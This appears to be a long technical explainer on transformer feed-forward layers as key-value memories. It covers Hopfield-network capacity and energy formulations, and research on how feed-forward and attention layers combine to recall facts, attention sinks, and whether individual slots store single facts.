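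With β = 1/√d_k, this update is the same as softmax attention whose keys and values are both the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues then multiply the result by another matrix to get a transformer's values. Dehghani restricts the equivalence to the case where keys and values are the same. When they differ, the layer is still a softmax lookup, but its output is not in general the next state of the same memory, so the convergence results don't apply.

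#### HopfieldLayer

Ramsauer and colleagues built several neural network layers from the update. HopfieldLayer is the closest to a feed-forward layer because its stored patterns are the same for every input. These patterns can be training examples or can be learned. With learned patterns, the layer performs the same operation as the 2017 attention over parameters. Ramsauer and colleagues describe the patterns as weights into hidden neurons with a softmax activation, and say that the layer can replace a fully connected layer.

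"Substitute" here means that the layer can take the same place in a network without necessarily computing the same function. In its basic form, HopfieldLayer is less flexible than a feed-forward layer. It computes all its values by multiplying the stored patterns by one shared matrix, so when there are more slots than dimensions, the values cannot all be chosen independently. For classification, Ramsauer and colleagues get around this by storing each input together with its label, comparing queries with the input part and returning the label part. Krotov and Hopfield divided patterns into keys and values in the same way.

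Their experiments provide little evidence about replacing a transformer's feed-forward layers. On 75 small classification datasets, their Hopfield network had the best average rank of the methods tested, but another network computed the stored patterns from each input, so the memory wasn't fixed. In four tests on drug design, the network looked up known cases, because the stored patterns were the training examples themselves, and it reached the best known result on two. For language models, the comparison with SwiGLU described earlier is better evidence. In that comparison, attention over learned keys and values did much worse than SwiGLU.

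### How many patterns fit

Capacity is the result for which modern Hopfield networks are best known. Krotov and Hopfield derive it for random patterns of N signs. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern's own term keeps each unit in place with an energy difference of about 2nN^(n−1). The other patterns add random noise, whose variance grows in proportion to their number. If the network is to keep all N units of a pattern correct, it can store about

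N^(n−1) / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln N)

patterns, where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. For N = 100, this gives 11 patterns for n = 2, about 360 for n = 3 and about 7,240 for n = 4. Krotov and Hopfield checked the prediction by storing 2,000 random patterns in 100 units and starting from 10,000 random states. With n = 2 and n = 3 the network failed to reconstruct the patterns. With n = 4 most runs ended exactly at a stored pattern, and with n = 5 or more all of them did.

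Dehghani points out that a capacity figure is incomplete without its success criterion. If each unit may be wrong with a probability of 0.5%, the capacity for n = 2 is the better-known 0.14N, or 14 patterns instead of 11. Similar patterns, which presumably include facts about related subjects, can also merge where random ones would not.

For softmax, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the dimension d. They draw the patterns at random from a sphere and count a pattern as stored if all states in a small region around it converge to a single point in that region. With probability 1 − p, the memory can hold at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where c depends on β and on the radius of the sphere. For β = 1, p = 0.001 and a radius of 3√(d − 1), c is slightly above 3. The theorem then guarantees about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions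 and about 10¹⁴ in 128.

#### The ceiling set by the hidden units

None of these formulas limits the number of hidden units. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) rewrites the memories as networks with two groups of neurons. One group holds the state, and the other has one hidden neuron for each stored pattern, whose connections are the pattern. In all the paper's models, the number of memories can't exceed the number of hidden neurons, so the capacity of a network with m hidden neurons and an interaction function of power n grows like the smaller of N^(n−1) and m.

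Exponential capacity thus means that softmax could keep exponentially many patterns apart if the network had a slot for each one. Storing 10¹⁴ patterns in 128 dimensions would take 10¹⁴ slots. A feed-forward layer has m slots, usually a few times d, so it can't have exponential capacity with softmax or any other function. Krotov and Hopfield likewise attribute the larger capacity of modern Hopfield networks to additional hidden neurons, which add connections to hold the information.

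A GPT-3 layer has d = 12,288 and m = 49,152. At that dimension, the formula for random binary patterns gives a capacity of about 650 patterns for n = 2 and 2.7 million for n = 3. With a ReLU-like activation (n = 2), the dimension would therefore be the limit, and most of the slots would be surplus. With a squared ReLU (n = 3), the limit would be the 49,152 slots.

This calculation shows that the large capacities come from interaction functions sharper than the one that corresponds to ReLU. It does not estimate how much GPT-3 stores, because GPT-3's weights are not random signs and the formula gives the number of patterns that a network can return to and stay in. A layer that runs once only needs to push the residual stream in a useful direction.

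### When is a transformer layer a gradient step?

Any feed-forward layer with separate output units is a gradient step on an energy. A transformer has no such units and instead adds the layer's output to the same vector that the layer read. For the update x + FF(x) to lower an energy, that energy must depend on x alone.

Such an energy exists if every value is proportional to its key, vᵢ = cᵢkᵢ. Let

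E(x) = −Σᵢ cᵢF(kᵢ · x), with F′ = f

Its gradient is −Σᵢ cᵢ f(kᵢ · x)kᵢ = −FF(x), so

x + FF(x) = x − ∇E(x)

For ReLU, this condition is also necessary, except when several slots become active at exactly the same boundary. A gradient step has a symmetric Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry. When x crosses the boundary where slot i becomes active, the layer's Jacobian changes by vᵢkᵢᵀ, which is symmetric only if vᵢ and kᵢ lie along the same line.

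The small layer used throughout fails this test. In each of its first two slots, the key equals the value, but the third slot, which the layer needs to compute a maximum, has the key (−1, 1) and the perpendicular value (1, 1). The layer therefore has no energy function of x.

#### What tied slots can recall

A tied slot, whose value is proportional to its key, can still recall something new by completing a pattern. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream represents Paris and the second France, and one slot has the key (1, 1) and the value (1, 1). The input (1, 0) contains only Paris and gets a score of 1, so a ReLU layer outputs (1, 1) and the stream becomes (2, 1), which adds France but also strengthens Paris, the original cue. The same slot adds Paris when the input is (0, 1), so it recalls in both directions. A slot with the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) adds France when the input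 contains Paris, but doesn't add Paris when the input contains only France. An ordinary feed-forward layer can learn either kind of slot, but only the tied one fits the Hopfield energy function.

#### Normalization and repeated steps

Even with tied weights, the steps may not converge. If we change the small layer's third value to match its key, the layer maps x = (2, 1) to x + FF(x) = (4, 2), then to (8, 4) and so on. The energy falls from −2.5 to −10 to −40 and has no minimum. Continuous Hopfield networks normally include a term that shrinks the state, such as the ½ x · x in the softmax energy, but a transformer's residual connection keeps all of x.

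Layer normalization can keep the energy from falling without limit. One of Krotov and Hopfield's 2020 models has the energy −Σᵢ F(ξᵢ · x/‖x‖), which depends only on the direction of x. The model's shrinking term can be set to zero, and the update then has the same form as a pre-norm feed-forward layer with tied weights, if the normalization is RMSNorm without a trained gain. So a tied layer of nearly the usual design would lower an energy if its steps were small enough.

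The proof also assumes that f never decreases, which is true of ReLU but not of GELU, whose output falls as z rises toward about −0.75. In addition, a transformer takes one full-sized step per layer, and each layer has different weights and thus a different energy. Ninety-six blocks would take one step each on 96 different energies, with attention layers in between, which is not the same as settling into a minimum of a single energy.

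#### Flat regions with ReLU

ReLU creates a further problem for the energy. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2024), in *Associative memory and dead neurons*, studied the energy in Krotov and Hopfield's general theory, which covers networks with ReLU neurons. When such a neuron is inactive, lowering its input further doesn't change the energy. The energy is therefore flat over an unbounded region, so it isn't enough by itself to locate the steady states or determine that they are stable.

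Fanaskov and Oseledets analyzed the equations directly and found that the dynamics are better behaved than the energy alone would indicate. Inactive neurons don't make a steady state unstable, and if a stable state touches a flat region, the network returns to that state from anywhere in the region. They also construct a slightly different system that has the same steady states and energies but no flat regions, and some versions of it allow asymmetric weights. The missing symmetry can therefore sometimes be overcome, but this fix applies to a recurrent network that runs until it settles, not to a layer that runs once.

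In the tied small layer, the input (−1, −2) lies in the flat region. No key matches it, so the energy is zero there and at all nearby points.

### Do trained layers tie their values to their keys?

Training doesn't force a transformer's values and keys to be related, but they may still become related. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tested whether they do by training GELU language models with 29 million to 405 million parameters and comparing them with released models. For each slot, they took the dot product of the value with the key, after adjusting the key for layer normalization and for the slope of the activation function on typical inputs. A positive result means the slot adds more of what it detected, and a negative result means it removes some.

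At the start of training, half the slots were negative, as expected by chance. After training, 83.2% were negative in the largest models, and 98.5% were negative among the 16 slots with the strongest relation in each block. The exceptions were mostly in the last blocks. The negative sign appeared within the first few percent of training, but it did not develop in training on the same words in random order.

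Oh and colleagues also tested the layer as a whole by keeping all its keys and values but randomly reassigning the values to different keys, up to 999 times. The trained layer's Jacobian was more symmetric than under any reassignment. Only about a third of this symmetry came from slots whose own key and value were related. The rest came from pairs of slots in which each responds to the direction the other writes.

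In another experiment, they shuffled the values partway through training and then continued training. Each value turned toward the one its new key had originally been paired with, while the keys hardly moved. When the shuffle came early in training, the loss recovered fully, even though the values only reached a cosine of about 0.5 with those original values. Training clearly produces the pairing between keys and values, but the model can do equally well with a different one.

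These results support one part of the Hopfield picture and contradict another. An energy function requires a symmetric Jacobian, and the trained layers' Jacobians are closer to symmetric than chance would predict. But the sign is wrong for a memory. If vᵢ = −kᵢ/2, the energy rises with the match, so each step moves the state away from the stored pattern. For example, a slot with the key (1, 0) and the value (−½, 0) turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 1), and repeating the step gives (0.5, 1) and then (0.25, 1). With ReLU, such a layer has its lowest energy in the flat region where no slot is active.

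Oh and colleagues leave open why training favors this arrangement. When they reversed the negative values, the model's output shifted toward common words, so the arrangement does affect predictions. Training may favor it because these slots partly replace the shrinking term that the residual connection lacks. A value with a negative dot product can also do more than cancel its key. It can have a large part perpendicular to the key, which a tied memory doesn't have, and this part carries new information to later layers.

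#### Gated layers

Gated layers show a different pattern. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between the value vᵢ and kᵢ, the input vector outside the activation function, in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In every model, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the late ones. When the gate is open, a slot strengthens the direction it detects if the cosine is positive and weakens it if the cosine is negative.

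The early layers of gated models therefore look more like a Hopfield memory than Oh and colleagues' GELU models do. The two measurements are hard to compare because the gate affects what a slot responds to. Oh and colleagues adjust their keys for this, but a cosine between weights doesn't account for it. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the strengthening slots enrich the representation of a subject, which is an early step in recalling a fact about it. They also note that a slot with a moderately positive cosine need not write back what it detected. It could detect Ireland and write the related concept Dublin, as a memory of facts would have to do.

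### Layers designed as energy steps

Designers can build the theory's conditions into a model if trained layers don't satisfy them. Fanaskov and Oseledets report that the Energy Transformer of 2023 used Krotov and Hopfield's framework to do this. In NRGPT, a 2025 design, the attention and feed-forward layers both come from the gradient of an energy function.

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, stay closer to current language models. They begin with a gated layer, whose coefficients are f(x · gᵢ)(x · kᵢ), and require each value to equal gᵢ, the vector inside the activation function. The layer is then one gradient step, starting from z = x, on the energy

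E(z) = −Σᵢ (x · kᵢ)F(z · gᵢ), with F′ = f

The factors x · kᵢ stay fixed while z changes, so each input x has its own energy function. This is a weaker notion of memory than Hopfield's, in which the state can start from any cue but always descends the same energy function toward the same set of stored patterns. Here a pattern gᵢ can attract the state for one input and repel it for another, depending on the sign of x · kᵢ.

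Xu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with these layers, with hundreds of millions of parameters. Tying the feed-forward layers raised perplexity, but it also removed a third of each gated layer's parameters. Widening the tied layers to restore the original parameter count lowered perplexity modestly but required more computation. Tying the attention layers in a similar way did little harm, although it removed half of their parameters. Untied values thus seem more useful in the feed-forward layer than in attention, though the feed-forward result partly reflects the smaller number of parameters.

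The same experiments tested whether repeated updates help. Taking a second gradient step within each tied layer consistently lowered perplexity, and tied attention with two steps could outperform the standard version. Tied feed-forward layers came closer to the standard ones but remained slightly worse. Three or more steps brought no consistent gain over two, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through many steps. Applying an ordinary feed-forward layer twice helped little or not at all. A second step is therefore useful when the layer has an energy function to descend, but these models took at most a few steps and did not run until they reached a stable state.

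*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) builds on a different part of Krotov and Hopfield's theory, in which attention results from assuming that the hidden neurons respond instantly to the state. Masumura and Taki let them respond with a delay, so that each attention layer averages its new scores with those carried over from the previous layer. This adds no parameters. It lowered the perplexity of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from 22.87 to 20.70, and of a 350-million-parameter one from 20.85 to 19.61. In a Llama-style model on the same text, perplexity fell much less, from 14.49 to 14.29.

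Masumura and Taki point out that their model's weights are not tied, so the guarantee of a falling energy no longer holds. Hopfield theory led them to a useful design but doesn't explain why it works. The design also has no direct equivalent for feed-forward layers. An attention layer can reuse earlier scores because its slots are the tokens of the text, which are the same in every layer, but a hidden unit in one feed-forward layer has no counterpart in the next.

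## What difference does it make that the slots do not depend on the context?

A feed-forward layer gives the same output whenever it receives the same vector as its query, whatever text that vector comes from. It therefore can't look anything up in the prompt. If its output at "of" depends on "Paris", an attention layer must already have added information about Paris to the vector at "of".

In self-attention, the text supplies the slots as well as the query:

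| | Feed-forward layer | Self-attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the keys and values | training | the tokens of the current text, multiplied by trained matrices |
| Number of slots | m, for every text | one for each visible token |
| Slots available at a position | all m | those of the current and earlier tokens, in a model that generates text |
| Effect of word order | only through the query | through the mask, the scores and the token vectors |
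| Lifetime of a slot | until further training | as long as the token stays in the context |

In each GPT-3 block, the feed-forward layer has 49,152 slots at every position. The block's 96 attention heads have one slot each at the first token and 196,608 in total at the end of a full 2,048-token context, four times as many as the feed-forward layer. The context slots are more constrained, though, because each head computes all its keys from the token vectors with a single matrix, while training can set every feed-forward key separately.

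### Separating the two memories

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of memory by training small Llama-style models with some weights frozen at their random initial values. In a retrieval task, the prompt listed up to 30 random pairs and then repeated the first half of one pair, and the model had to give the second half. In a memorization task, the model had to learn 262,144 random pairs during training.

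| Model | Retrieval from the prompt | Memorization | Bits stored per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| random feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| random query and key matrices | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| random attention coefficients, the same for every text | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

With random feed-forward layers, the model could still retrieve any pair from the prompt, but it memorized few of the training pairs. It had half as many trained parameters as the standard model and also stored less per parameter. With fixed attention coefficients, the model memorized two thirds of the training pairs but mostly failed to retrieve pairs from the prompt, because its heads couldn't give more weight to the matching pair.

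The separation is incomplete, since every restricted model memorized less than the standard one. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers jointly contribute to memorization. Random query and key matrices did little harm to retrieval, because the vectors they multiply can still adapt during training.

### How the two memories combine to recall a fact

To recall a fact, a language model seems to use its fixed slots first and its context slots second. The main evidence comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Each prompt contained a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and they kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly,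 in this case with "Apple".

One experiment blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens, in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

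Next, they multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final vector, and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the output of ten early feed-forward layers to zero at this position reduced that share by about 88% in GPT-2. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

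Finally, they checked which layers supplied the answer at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The heads did more than copy the strongest item in the subject's vector, since the answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, out of about 50,000 tokens.

If this account is right, the feed-forward layers at "Paris" add France to the vector there, along with much else. They add the same mixture whatever question follows, because the relation comes later in the text and the mask keeps it from influencing the vector at "Paris". An attention head at "of" then uses the relation to pick out France, so it reads a context slot whose content came partly from fixed slots.

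The account has weaknesses. Reading an intermediate vector with the unembedding matrix is only approximate, especially in early layers, and the 88% drop measures words related to the subject rather than the correct answer.

Under this account, attention heads can store facts too. A head's slots depend on the context, but the matrices that fill them do not. In 30.2% of the cases in which attention supplied GPT-2's answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose value and output matrices map one of the subject's tokens to that answer. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model that recalls facts without a feed-forward layer. One head turns the relation into the sum of all answers of the right type, such as all countries, and another uses the subject to filter out the wrong ones.

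### Tests on newer models

Later studies support the order of events but disagree about where in the model those events happen. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking experiment in English and other languages. In both cases, information from the subject and the relation reached the last position mainly in layers 10 to 20.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used a different test on four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test replaces the vector at the last position of one prompt with the corresponding vector from another. If a prompt about the capital of France receives the vector from a prompt about the language of France and the model answers "French", the vector controls the relation. If the vector instead comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", the vector controls the subject.

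The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the subject, counting each from the layer where the replacement worked in more than 40% of cases. With a threshold of 50%, the gap was 4 to 10 layers, but the order was the same in every model.

Agarwal also replaced the vector at the subject's own token. In early layers this changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the vector at the last position changed it in about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed. Agarwal concludes that the model has the knowledge early and only moves it to the last position late. But replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The high rate in early layers shows that the subject's identity is available there, but not that the model has already retrieved "Tokyo".

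In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how much processing the subject's vector needs. They fixed the vector after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same one at that position. On average, the model still answered correctly when they fixed it around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several of these early layers. For about 80% of facts, they also found a second set of layers that worked, usually deeper in the model, though the model may not normally use this set.

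These results agree with early enrichment, but they don't show that the answer is already in the subject's vector, because later layers still process the other positions. In Llama, supplying only the finished vector to the later layers restored the answer in about 56% of cases. In the others, the model also needed earlier versions of the vector. Each layer in this test includes both attention and a feed-forward layer, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

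The evidence for the role of the feed-forward layers is least clear in Qwen models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by adding noise to the subject's embedding and then restoring the outputs of individual layers. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers generally helped most. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. But a second test, which kept the most important layers in their damaged state, suggested that the feed-forward layers matter more. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping feed-forward layers damaged removed 84% of the recovery, while keeping attention layers damaged removed only 8%.

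A third test set the outputs of five neighboring layers to zero and again showed that early attention is important in Qwen. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in attention. But early attention could also matter because it assembles the query. If a name consists of several tokens, attention must combine them at the last one before any feed-forward slot can respond to the whole name. Choe and colleagues mention differences in how models split names into tokens as one possible cause, but leave the question open.

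Feed-forward layers may also contribute later in the sentence. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) identified enrichment and extraction at the relation's position as well as the subject's. At a position after the subject, the query can contain both the subject and the relation, so a slot could respond to the combination of "Paris" and "capital of" instead of returning everything about Paris.

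Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation just before the model produced the answer. A linear classifier could tell five relations apart with 90–91% accuracy from the outputs of individual attention heads and 80–86% accuracy from feed-forward outputs. Passing the heads' contributions through the feed-forward layer did not improve accuracy. This fits the claim that attention delivers the relation, though a classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

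The same route also carries false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B, information flows strongly from the subject to the last position both for true answers and for hallucinations that rest on associations with the subject. The flow was weak only for hallucinations with little connection to the subject. A strong flow is therefore a sign that the model is recalling something about the subject, which may be true or false.

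### When the query already contains the answer

A slot that becomes active just before the model answers "France" may not have stored that answer. Suppose the query has three coordinates: a number a that encodes a city's country, a number b that encodes its language, and r, which is 1 if the text asks for the country and 0 if it asks for the language. Two slots are enough to select the right number:

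ReLU(a + 10r − 10) + ReLU(b − 10r)

If Paris has a = 3 and b = 5, the first slot outputs 3 for the country and the second outputs 5 for the language. If Tokyo has a = 4 and b = 2, the same slots output 4 and 2. The query contains the facts, and each slot only selects one of them. Removing the first slot would therefore erase the country of every city, whereas removing a slot from a lookup table would erase a single fact.

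Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that training can produce this kind of selector. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. After training, they could read the answer directly from the subject's embedding, using a linear map for each relation. They then invented new facts and gave each subject an embedding that encoded its new answers in the same way. Without further training, the feed-forward layer answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, which a layer that had stored the old facts could not do.

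The result depends on trainable embeddings. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed them at random values, the same architecture could still learn every fact, but it had to store the facts in its other weights. With 16 relations, it then needed at least 512 dimensions instead of 128.

The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. When the trained embeddings had too few dimensions, 78–84% of errors were answers to a different question about the right subject, as if a model asked which country Paris is in had replied "French". At similar accuracy, such answers made up 39% of errors with random embeddings and 84% with trained ones.

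In pretrained models the evidence is only correlational. On Wikipedia facts that three such models recalled correctly, linear maps from the subject's vector identified the answer's first token 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The signal was present in the embeddings but strongest about three quarters of the way through the model, so earlier layers probably add much of the information that later layers select.

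A slot can therefore be necessary for a correct answer without storing it. To test whether a slot stores the answer, one can change the answer encoded in the query and leave the slot alone. If the output stays the same, the slot supplies the answer. If the output changes to the new answer, the slot only selects what the query already encodes. In a deep model, earlier layers must have put that answer into the query, so they are the next place to look for its source.

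#### Two facts in a row

Although feed-forward slots are permanent, a vector passes through each layer only once. To find the mother of someone's wife in a single pass, a model that looks up one fact after the other must find the wife in an earlier layer than the mother. If the fact about the mother is stored only in a layer before the one where the model finds the wife, the model can't go back to it.

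Ravfogel and colleagues prove that writing down the intermediate answer removes this difficulty in their setting. The wife's name becomes a new token that starts again at the first layer, so a single layer can answer a chain of any length, one step at a time. Yu and colleagues instead changed the architecture so that lower layers can attend to vectors from higher layers at other positions. With this change, a one-layer transformer performed as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer. They also found that many failures on two-step questions come from conflicting candidate answers, so the order of the layers is not the only obstacle.

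### Attention as a network whose weights come from the text

Conversely, an attention head is a two-layer network with one hidden unit per token, and both of its weight matrices are computed from the text. He, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Linear-Time Global Visual Modeling without Explicit Attention* that this explains why attention requires so much computation for long inputs. With N tokens, each of N queries passes through a network with N hidden units, so the computation grows with N².

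In an ordinary network, training can shape the role of each hidden unit, but in attention each hidden unit is tied to one token. Lu and Yang therefore predicted that attention would improve if it could learn to mix its hidden units. In a small language model with a fixed number of parameters, adding such mixing to ReLU attention lowered the loss from 3.08 to 3.00.

The mixing worked only when the tokens were numbered backward from the current one. In versions without the parameter limit, numbering them from the beginning of the text raised the loss from 3.05 to 4.36. The seventeenth token of a text can be anything, and its distance from the current token grows with every new token. A feed-forward layer doesn't have this problem, because its seventeenth slot has the same key and value in every text.

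Lu and Yang also predicted that shrinking the value side would do more harm than shrinking the query and key side, because the value and output matrices limit the directions in which a head can write, while the query and key matrices affect only how it weights its slots. This was true with softmax attention, where shrinking the value side gave a loss of 3.14, compared with 3.10 for the query and key side. With ReLU attention the order reversed, with losses of 3.13 for the value side and 3.18 for the query and key side.

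He and colleagues asked whether the weights written by the text could have a fixed size. In their image models, a layer's weights are W₀ + ΔW(X), where training sets W₀ and a summary of the whole image X determines ΔW. The layer combines a fixed memory with one written by the input, and its computation grows only in proportion to N. On ImageNet, adding ΔW to a small convolutional network raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.8%. A slightly different small version reached 76.3%, compared with 72.2% for a standard vision transformer of similar size. This approach may not work for looking up exact details in a long text, because a summary of fixed size can't keep an unlimited number of unrelated pairs apart.

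### Fixed slots inside attention

Ordinary attention can contain a fixed slot even if nobody designed one. In a model that generates text, the mask lets the first token attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that no other token updates the first token's vector. If every text begins with the same marker, each head gets the same key and value from that marker every time, just as it would from a persistent vector.

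This slot often becomes an attention sink, which takes up weight that the head doesn't need elsewhere. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) recounts that researchers were already calling this behavior "null attention" or a "no-op" in 2019. It also suggests why the first token becomes the sink. Before training, when the weights are random, vectors at later positions average over more tokens and so vary less, which makes the first one stand out.

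A sink whose value vector is zero can nearly switch off a head without storing anything. If "Paris", "capital" and "of" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a sink with a score of 0 leaves them 92% of the attention weight, while a sink with a score of 5 leaves them 7%.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested models in which each head had an extra trained key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this new slot, and the models performed about as well as before. Adding trained values without trained keys did not move the sink. A sink therefore needs a key that attracts attention, but the value attached to that key can be zero.

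Other evidence suggests that natural sinks do add something, though not facts about the subject of a text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites measurements showing that the sinks' contribution to a head's output points in nearly the same direction at every token, like a bias. This result is informative only for heads with several sinks, because a head with one sink can only multiply that sink's value vector by different positive numbers, which never changes its direction.

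*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that also process images and sound, and found that the keys and values of sinks are small but structured. Setting one important dimension of the keys to zero sharply reduced the attention that sinks received. The values again acted as a shared bias, which can't by itself distinguish Paris from Tokyo.

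Designers can also add such slots deliberately. Titans, a design Google researchers published at the end of 2024, places trained persistent tokens before the text. Under the usual causal mask, these tokens can attend only to one another, so they provide the same keys and values for every text.

The role of persistent slots probably depends on the model's other components. In the 2019 speech recognition network, which kept its feed-forward components, the slots may mainly have absorbed unused attention. The all-attention models had no feed-forward layers, so their slots probably stored information as well. Setting the slots' values to zero while keeping their keys would test this, because it would remove any stored information but largely preserve the slots' ability to absorb attention.

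## Does one slot hold one fact?

If a feed-forward layer is a memory, the obvious guess is that each slot holds one item, like a row in a table. One slot would store (Paris, capital of, France). Its key would match vectors that combine Paris with a request for the country, and its value would raise the score of "France". On a weaker reading, training spreads each fact over many slots, and each slot takes part in many facts. The slot is then only a unit of arithmetic, one term in a long sum. The two readings predict different things:

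| | One fact per slot | Facts spread over slots |
|---|---|---|
| Slots that matter for one prediction | one or a few | many |
| The layer's top token | the top token of the matching slot | often the top token of no slot |
| Texts that activate a slot | those that call for one fact | a mixture |
| Effect of removing a slot | erases one fact | slightly weakens many |
| Most facts a layer can hold | m, the number of slots | grows with the number of weights, 2md |

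A model could also do both, giving some facts their own slots and spreading out the rest.

### How slots combine

In the paper that described these layers as memories, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 slots in each layer. For each of 160 random slots, they collected the 25 passages of training text that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages, and found at least one for every slot and 3.6 on average. One slot in layer 5 responded both to text ending in the word "press" and to text about the news media. Other slots responded to text about television shows, or to text ending in a range of times. These patterns are much broader than a single fact.

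Geva and colleagues multiplied each slot's value by the unembedding matrix and compared the highest-scoring token with the word that came next in the passage that activated the slot most strongly. If each slot stored one association, the two would usually agree. They almost never agreed in the first ten layers, and in the upper layers they agreed for at most 3.5% of slots. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are clearly related, but the exact matches expected of a lookup table are rare.

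The test is strict, since it uses a single passage and only the top token. A more lenient version took the 100 values with the most confident predictions and checked 50 passages for each. For 46 of those values, at least one passage continued with the predicted word. The most reliable published examples complete stock phrases, such as "part" after "in large" and "line" after "ship of the".

The strongest evidence comes from comparing a whole layer's output with its individual slots. Geva and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 passages it had not seen in training. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 slots, or roughly 400 to 2,000, were active at once. In every layer, the output's top token differed from the top token of every slot for at least about 68% of the passages.

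A sum can easily produce this result. Suppose two slots are active, both with a coefficient of 1, and their values add these amounts to the scores of three tokens:

| | Germany | France | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot for European countries | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Slot for French things | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The layer's top token is "France", although one slot favors "Germany" and the other "Paris". The answer comes from the overlap between two slots that each store something less specific than the answer, whereas a lookup can return only what one of its slots stores.

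Both percentages need qualification. A slot counts as active however small its coefficient, so many of the hundreds of active slots may barely affect the output. In Csordás and colleagues' ReLU model, fewer than 10% of the slots were active. On the other hand, the remaining 32% of passages are not all lookups, because a match with any of 4,096 values counts, even by coincidence. In 60% of the matches, the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of". The result also held in the upper layers, where the unembedding matrix is a better guide to what a value means.

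The same kind of mixing occurs between layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token of the residual stream, the new top token was usually one that had been first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. It was rarely the layer's top token.

### Slots compared with learned features

If slots mix several patterns, another unit might describe the layer better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a long learned list. A transcoder learns to produce a similar sum from the layer's input, so it acts as a sparser substitute for the layer. Both take a lot of compute to train and only approximate the layer's output.

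*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared these features with the slots a model already has. The table gives some results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 slots per layer.

| Measure | All slots | Ten most active slots | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output reproduced | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
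| Automatic description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Separating correlated concepts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

For automatic description, a language model summarizes when a feature is active, then uses that summary to predict whether the feature will be active in new text. The classification measure tests whether a few features are enough to detect a property such as sentiment. The last row measures how much one simple concept, such as words that start with "S", is split across several features.

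Slots score close to learned features on most measures, better on the last one, and clearly worse at separating correlated concepts. But the untrained layer scores 0.679 for automatic description, only 0.031 below the trained slots, so this score is weak evidence that the slots are meaningful.

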